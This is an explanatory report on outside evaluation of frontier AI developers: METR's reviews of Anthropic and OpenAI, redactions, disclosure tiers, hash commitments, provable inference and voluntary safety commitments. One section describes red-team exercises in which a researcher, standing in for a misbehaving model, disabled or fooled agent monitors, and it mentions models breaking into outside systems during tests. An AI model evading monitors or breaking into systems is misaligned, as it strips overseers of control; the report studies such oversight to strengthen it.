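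The biggest weakness was that any company could leave silently until it approved the release of its non-public information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, and the remaining companies' results would then have made the industry look safer than it was. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell from the report whether a fifth dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. The report states that, apart from the exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. But METR also disclosed that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. Readers can therefore take such a statement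 to mean that nothing crucial is missing, but the developer may still have removed other details.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit and objected only to the more serious redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

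These choices all favoured the companies, so the report is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh. This matters for the reassuring half of the conclusion, and for readers who want to know which company was safest. It doesn't undermine the warning about small rogue deployments, which METR published despite the pressure. METR stands by all its conclusions and has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

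### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can test things that are difficult to study from outside. In an exercise published in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they have to do much of their planning in readable text.

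A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. The results came out on 22 October but described the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

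In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators could then check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the practice without waiting for its rivals.

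On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received Anthropic equipment and workspace. They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

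Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is harder to achieve here than expertise, because nobody without the same access can rerun the tests.

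In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it has depends on Anthropic's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

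Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But the comparison with banks still fails on the most important point, because bank supervisors get their powers from the law and a bank can't send them home when it dislikes their findings. METR's staff can tell the public about a problem, but they can't order Anthropic to fix it. Six people also can't watch everything at a large company, so they have to choose what to examine and depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look.

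Working beside a company's employees every day could also make evaluators more sympathetic to them. The September letter's proposal for several evaluators in each company would help, since a team that had grown too lenient would risk another team publicly contradicting it.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's study of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic used more internal evidence than METR's earlier reviews of the company. The study began on 12 August, before the October announcement, and ended on 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it for those 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

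Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that the estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

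Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Access affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and attributes the increase to the inclusion of more internal models.

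The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR analysed the same kind of data in other reasonable ways, it got figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR doesn't know how closely progress on them matches progress on less tidy work.

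METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR called its judgement about AI's share substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

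The published benchmark figures are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, so outsiders can't confirm METR's conclusion from them alone. The conclusion also rests on evidence outsiders can't see, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR quoted Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

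METR had the right to disclose this, and did so with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This reliance is most serious for its claims about the future. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

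Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might reach a different estimate, and a second evaluator with the same access could test this without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

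METR also disclosed that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that can drop a question can keep the answer out of a report without redacting anything. METR also reported that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

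Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to rely on outside verification alone. She pointed out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore often have to decide for themselves what counts as evidence, and if that reasoning stays private, other researchers can't find its mistakes or turn it into a common standard.

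Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having on these terms. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. A subpoena would let people with legal authority over the company see the evidence while keeping it from competitors, but legislators would need expert help to interpret it.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak openly, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how risky speaking openly can seem. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.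 It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

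Both accounts could be partly true. If Korbak told METR something that company policy did not allow him to share, OpenAI and Korbak could sincerely disagree about whether he had mishandled sensitive information or was doing his job of working with an evaluator. The public accounts don't show what he shared or which rule applied, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable policy or punishing candour.

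Whichever account is right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator have a reason to say less in the next interview. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing with each evaluator on written rules for what staff may share and through which channels, and by protecting anyone who follows them. Evaluators could then publish the rules with their findings, so readers would know how freely interviewees could speak.

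## What do developers have good reason to withhold?

Some of the secrecy around evaluations is justified. A company that published everything it knew about a model could help terrorists, spoil its own tests and reveal its methods to competitors. But each of these reasons applies only to certain kinds of information, and companies also withhold some that none of them applies to.

### Details that could help someone cause harm

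The questions and answers in a realistic test on biological weapons may amount to instructions for making such a weapon. A working jailbreak is also dangerous to publish, because anyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the fault.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from biological tests by who should see it. The tiers reflect early thinking among the member companies of the Forum, an industry body, so they are a useful guide to what developers consider safe to publish.

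| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question and field, the type of test, participants' expertise, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings, the study's limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and known researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques used to enhance the model |
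| Those directly responsible for safety, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, the data used to improve its biology scores, and private test sets |

The public tier includes a sample question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included a sample question. The tier also includes human scores and any doubts about a study's statistical power, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to omit these.

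Elicitation is a harder case, because describing how testers got more out of a model could help an attacker do the same. The Forum puts these details in the middle tier, although many experts wanted them public. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish how many hours testers spent and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. This would at least help readers judge whether the testers tried hard enough to support a claim of safety.

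Eight of the 18 items can move between tiers depending on the results. If a test exposes a weakness that attackers could exploit, for example, the company may withhold the name of the model. This is sensible for a single test but can mislead readers about the results as a whole. If a company runs ten tests and withholds two because the results are alarming, readers see only the eight reassuring ones. The company could avoid this by saying how many tests it withheld and publishing the overall risk level, which the Forum thinks can stay public even when a model crosses a danger threshold. The Forum also suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

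Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because such results are usually less useful to an attacker and the company may be relying on them to justify a release.

### Questions that would leak into training data

Publishing a test can lead to contamination. Withholding a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can generate similar material from the published ones and train on it. ISED therefore argues that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of a test, though they still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

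This justifies hiding the questions but not the number of questions, the settings or the scores. For datasets too dangerous to release, the Canadian institute recommends publishing an account of how the evaluators built and checked them, along with general information about their contents and possibly some invented examples. Evaluators could do the same for questions they are protecting from contamination. They could also publish the whole test once they stop using it, so others could check the old scores.

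The risk of contamination is also a reason to keep test questions from developers. The Canadian institute thinks impartial outside bodies are well suited to holding the secret part of a test. A developer that keeps its own test private protects the test from rivals, but outsiders still have to trust the developer not to train on it.

### Trade secrets and help for rivals

Anthropic says some information, such as details about computing power and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish. When it removed most of METR's key evidence in November 2026, it said the material could accelerate other developers. Helping rivals could harm the public as well as Anthropic if it left less time for safety work. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's profits, so outsiders can't easily tell which concern led to it.

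Methods are usually easier to copy than results. A competitor that reads how Anthropic trains its models could try the same technique, but learning that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research wouldn't show it how to do the same. In November, Anthropic let METR publish more about its private estimate than Anthropic's own August report had given, so revealing those details was evidently not very dangerous by then.

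A result alone can help a competitor by showing that a line of research is worth pursuing. METR also found that some of the redacted material was hard to describe clearly without giving it away. In such cases a company could publish a range, publish the figure once it is out of date, or report growth from a starting value of 100 instead of the actual amounts.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to let each other see almost all of their AI research. Cotra likes the idea but accepts that the companies would lose nearly all of their extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead.

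Her account of the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that secrecy has drawbacks too. METR had to show that each question it asked the companies was obviously connected to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence, and when a wider group of experts could, they raised many new considerations. The redaction statement that METR published with the report doesn't show what METR would have found if it could have asked broader questions.

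### Legal exposure

If a company publishes evidence that its model could cause harm, someone who is later harmed can use that evidence to argue that the company knew of the danger. Companies have good reason to worry about this, but it's a poor justification for secrecy. Worse findings carry more legal risk, so a company that withheld findings for this reason would hide the ones the public most needs to know about. If every developer had to disclose the same things, the most candid company would at least not be the only one taking this risk.

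Companies also have narrower legal duties, such as protecting customers' privacy and keeping agreements with the owners of private tests. They can often meet these duties by removing names and publishing totals.

Legal risk is, in one respect, a reason to publish more. Cotra writes that companies find it very difficult, both socially and legally, to share detailed information privately with competitors. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, and researchers at AI companies have told her they read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas.

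Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a way to stop companies from using these reasons to withhold too much. Each company would publish a policy that allows it to redact only key trade secrets and very dangerous details, and would mark any redaction that hides something important about the level of risk. Named outsiders with no conflict of interest would check whether the company had followed its policy and whether the redactions were reasonable regardless of the policy. The second check matters because a company could write a policy loose enough to permit almost any redaction.

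### Public evidence or a trusted verdict

Information too sensitive to publish may still be safe to share privately. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix a problem. METR's options are to publish the evidence, give it to a government, give it to vetted researchers, or show it to a trusted intermediary that reports back. A government may be able to act on what it reads, and vetted researchers can look for mistakes. If only an intermediary sees the evidence, everyone else mostly has to accept its judgement.

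Cotra argues in a September 2026 essay for publishing as much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions as possible, for three reasons. Companies need enough detail about what their competitors do to try it on their own systems, and existing reports rarely provide it. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards, and they have different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them but they have much less to gain from faster progress. Finally, published evidence lets other experts judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one.

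Anthropic argues for giving a few outside evaluators deep access and having them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". It wants evaluators to understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. They can study training records and internal messages that no company would publish and that most readers would need an expert to interpret. Staff might also write less down if they expected everything to become public.

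Anthropic and Cotra partly agree, since Anthropic wants evaluators to share some evidence and Cotra accepts that they will have to leave some out. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers had to trust METR not to lie, but they didn't have to rely on its judgement about difficult scientific questions.

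When an evaluator reports a conclusion but not the evidence behind it, how much readers lose depends on the question. If the evaluator reports that a company's monitoring failed to cover some of its AI agents, readers lose little by not seeing the logs. They lose more if the conclusion is about the speed-up in Anthropic's research, because experts could interpret much of the hidden evidence in several ways. Cotra therefore has the better argument on that question.

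Evaluators can nearly always describe the terms they worked under, even when developers withhold the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access, and asks companies to actively help them do so.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A company can keep a document private and prove later that it hasn't changed it. Suppose a developer plans to give a model 200 biology questions, with one attempt at each and no tools, and to strengthen its safeguards if the model scores above 60%. It writes this plan in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters called a hash. It publishes the hash on a dated page before the test begins.

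A year later, the developer publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can run the formula again and compare the result with the original hash. If the developer had changed 60% to 70%, the hashes would not match. To cheat, it would have had to prepare two plans with the same hash in advance, which would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts by publicly known methods.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose a company left it out and published the hash of a single digit, 1 if its model had crossed a threshold and 0 if it had not. The hash of 1 begins with 6b86b273 and the hash of 0 with 5feceb66, so anyone could find the answer in seconds by hashing both digits.

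A hash on a dated page proves that the file existed by that date and hasn't changed since, but not that the developer followed the plan or reported the result truthfully. As with any plan registered in private, the developer could also prepare several and reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should publish a single numbered list with a hash for each test. If a developer listed 30 tests and later revealed 28, readers would know that two were missing, even if the developer had a good reason to keep them secret.

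### Testing a model without seeing everything

Under structured access, an evaluator can use a model or dataset for agreed purposes without receiving a copy. This protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because when an evaluator runs secret questions on the developer's servers, the developer receives them and could save them for training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection, and that current methods protect evaluators particularly badly. Evaluators can use a held-out set of questions to detect that a model does suspiciously well on the public ones, but only as long as the held-out set stays secret.

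*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes combining several methods. Each released version of a model would have a hash in its name, so that users could tell when the company had changed the model. The company would run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can certify which software it ran, and keep a complete record. It would also deposit an exact copy of the model with a third party and publish the model once conditions fixed in advance were met, for example when public models had overtaken it on every risk the company tracks.

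This would let outsiders repeat the tests years later and check whether the transcripts were genuine. Until then, they would have to trust the maker of the secure hardware. A complete record of one run also wouldn't show how many practice runs the company had done elsewhere.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An evaluator normally can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers get. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it could reveal that an insider had tampered with a model.

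Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It then sends a mathematical proof with each answer. The proof lets a user check that the answer came from the committed model, without revealing anything about the weights.

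Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a paper from February 2026, reported that the best existing method was thousands of times slower than running the model normally. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much work per processor, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. It handles about 110 tokens a second, and a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

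At those rates, a test of 200 questions, with eight attempts at each and 1,024 tokens per attempt, would take about four hours to prove and seven and a half hours to check, and the proofs would take up 30 gigabytes. That is practical for an evaluation but requires too much computation for most everyday use. Long tests of AI agents would require much more.

People still need to check the system. Anthropic doesn't promise that the research paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match, and the software that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. Even a flawless proof would show only which model produced an answer, not whether the answer was true, the model was safe or the company had published all its results.

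The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the centre of the 2025 dispute over Meta's leaderboard score. If Meta had published a commitment to the downloadable version and Arena had required a matching proof with every answer, the experimental version would have failed the check on its first vote.

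## What have companies promised to disclose, and have they kept the promises?

Developers largely decide what to withhold, but they have made public promises about what they will disclose. The main ones are three joint sets of commitments, from July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026, and the safety frameworks of individual companies. The 2023 commitments come closest to promising the public a report on each new model. The 2026 commitments give outside auditors a larger role, but they don't include a promise to share the auditors' findings with anyone outside the company.

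### July 2023: a report on each significant release

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within the agreement's scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the performance limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

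This wording covers the limitations of the model but not those of the evidence. A company could keep the promise by publishing scores and a warning about hallucinations, without disclosing how hard it had tried to bring out the model's abilities. In the first commitment, the companies promise internal and external red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and say they will draw on independent experts. The commitment doesn't specify what access the experts should have, whether they may publish their findings or who pays them.

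It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. They apply to models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every major model since, and OpenAI probably broke its promise when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. If it means the day of release, a company has to publish a report only when its model is more powerful than every rival, and OpenAI kept its promise.

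### May 2024: the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers, Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework should set out the point at which a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do if a model approached it.

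The signatories also promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They promise to be open with the public about how they carry out these commitments, unless publishing the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

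In the last commitment, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company can therefore comply by saying that no outsider took part.

Unlike the 2023 text, the Seoul commitments don't mention a report on each model. Outsiders can most easily check the promise to publish a framework, because it is the only one with a date. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

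### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Some frameworks are more specific about publication than the joint commitments. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability and its reasons for releasing the model. The promise applies to "major deployments", and OpenAI may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI promises outside tests of dangerous capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible.

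In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to provide summaries of its capability and safeguard assessments when it deployed a model. It also promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Google DeepMind focused on disclosure to governments in its February 2025 framework, saying it would "aim to" inform the relevant authorities if a model reached a critical threshold and posed a serious risk to the public that Google had not reduced.

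A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but strengthened its disclosure commitments by promising to publish risk reports every three to six months. Its reports of February and August 2026 kept to that schedule. Whether Anthropic has kept its promises therefore depends on which version of its framework it is judged against.

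### September 2026: the White House accord

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported. The next agreement with the companies came that autumn, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

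*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord. The accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and a second page for signatures.

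Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
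3. The company will partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. The signatories say these layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public's confidence would have to rest on knowing that an audit had happened. The accord also asks auditors to assess a company's controls, which is different from checking the test results in its system cards. A company with excellent controls could still publish misleading benchmark scores.

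The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published a list. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, however long the audit took.

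The word "hire" in the December list could also matter. The September text asks companies to partner with an auditor or evaluator, which could include METR, though METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Taken literally, "hire" might exclude unpaid reviews and require every signatory to pay an evaluator.

The table compares the three joint agreements on the points that matter most for interpreting test results.

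| Agreement | What companies promise to publish | Outside testing | Deadline for test results | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A report on each significant release, covering safety evaluations and the model's limitations | Red-teaming that draws on independent experts | None | Not mentioned |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A safety framework, and information on how the company follows it | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | None | Not mentioned |
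| White House, September 2026 | A roadmap for safety controls, added in December | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | None | Not mentioned |

### Two studies of the promises

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tested compliance with the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

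These figures don't mean that the companies broke about half their promises. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and companies have some reason to hide their defences from thieves. The method works much better for the sixth commitment, because if a company has promised to publish a report and nobody can find one, the missing report is itself the evidence of a breach.

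In the second study, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI graded the quality of the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The frameworks generally didn't include a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, or the level of capability at which it would pause development.

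A company that promised very little could do badly in a study of what companies promise but well in a study of compliance, because it had less to comply with. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the text of the frameworks, and Wang and colleagues couldn't see what happened inside the companies, so neither study shows whether a company quietly ignored its own framework when it decided to release a model.

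### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

The best-known complaint about a broken promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April. In between, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the March version was an experimental release. She said Google had already tested it for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

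In late August, 60 British members of parliament and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of the tests. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, rigorously check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

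The reply is mainly about testing, while the letter was largely about publication. Both sides could be right about the facts, so the dispute depends on the wording of the commitments:

- Google had to assess the model's risks before deploying it. It says it did, and nobody has shown otherwise.
- It had to be open with the public about how it carried out its commitments. The text sets no deadline, so a card that arrived three weeks late arguably still counts.
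- It had to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its models. The text doesn't require names or dates, and a general statement that outsiders ran tests might be enough.

On a literal reading, then, the parliamentarians can't prove that Google broke its commitment. But disclosing a model's risks is meant to let people consider them before they rely on it, and people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without that information, so Google fell short of the commitment's purpose. Calling the release experimental is a weak defence, because the label didn't reduce the risks to people already using the model.

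The critics would have had a better case under the 2023 commitments, in which companies explicitly promised a report for each significant release. Google had boasted about the model's benchmark scores at launch, so it could hardly have argued that the release was insignificant or that the model was no more powerful than the existing frontier. But the 2023 text doesn't require companies to publish the report on the same day as the model.

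### Why breaches are hard to prove

Promises are much easier to check when they include dates and numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It could identify even such a short delay because its policy had set a three-month interval between evaluations. By contrast, people still disagree about whether Google's three-week delay broke a promise.

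A company can keep a promise to "aim to" or "consider" doing something without doing it, because these verbs describe an intention or a state of mind. If Google DeepMind aims to inform a government about a dangerous model and then doesn't, it could truthfully say that it had aimed to. A company can show that it considered an outside evaluation by producing the minutes of a meeting, even if the evaluation changed nothing, but outsiders rarely see those minutes.

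Nobody is responsible for settling such disputes. Although the UK and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, the commitments give neither the power to investigate a complaint. The parliamentarians published their letter and Google issued its statement, but there was no process for examining the evidence and reaching a finding.

The accord has the same weakness. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it only "morally binding". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would act against misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency and the most natural one to pursue a company for misleading the public about its promises.

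The fourth layer of the accord, the independent board committee, might partly fill this gap, because directors can demand documents that outsiders can't. But shareholders choose the directors, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. If a committee criticised him, he could replace its members the following year.

### The case for voluntary rules

The first advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. An imperfect promise that applies now may do more good than a better law that takes three years to pass. Trump and the six companies announced their accord on the day they met, while Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force.

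Voluntary commitments can also apply across borders. The Seoul commitments cover companies from China, Europe, the Gulf and North America, and no single legislature could have imposed the same duties on all of them.

A third argument is that the companies understand their models better than any regulator does. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity. This supports letting companies help design the tests, but it is a poor reason to let them decide whether they have passed. The harder a model is to understand from outside, the more the public needs someone other than the company to have access to it and check the company's account.

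Voluntary promises can also develop into law. Safety frameworks, for example, began as voluntary documents and later became part of binding rules. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and the companies that signed commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. Trying out a rule voluntarily lets people find its faults before it becomes hard to change.

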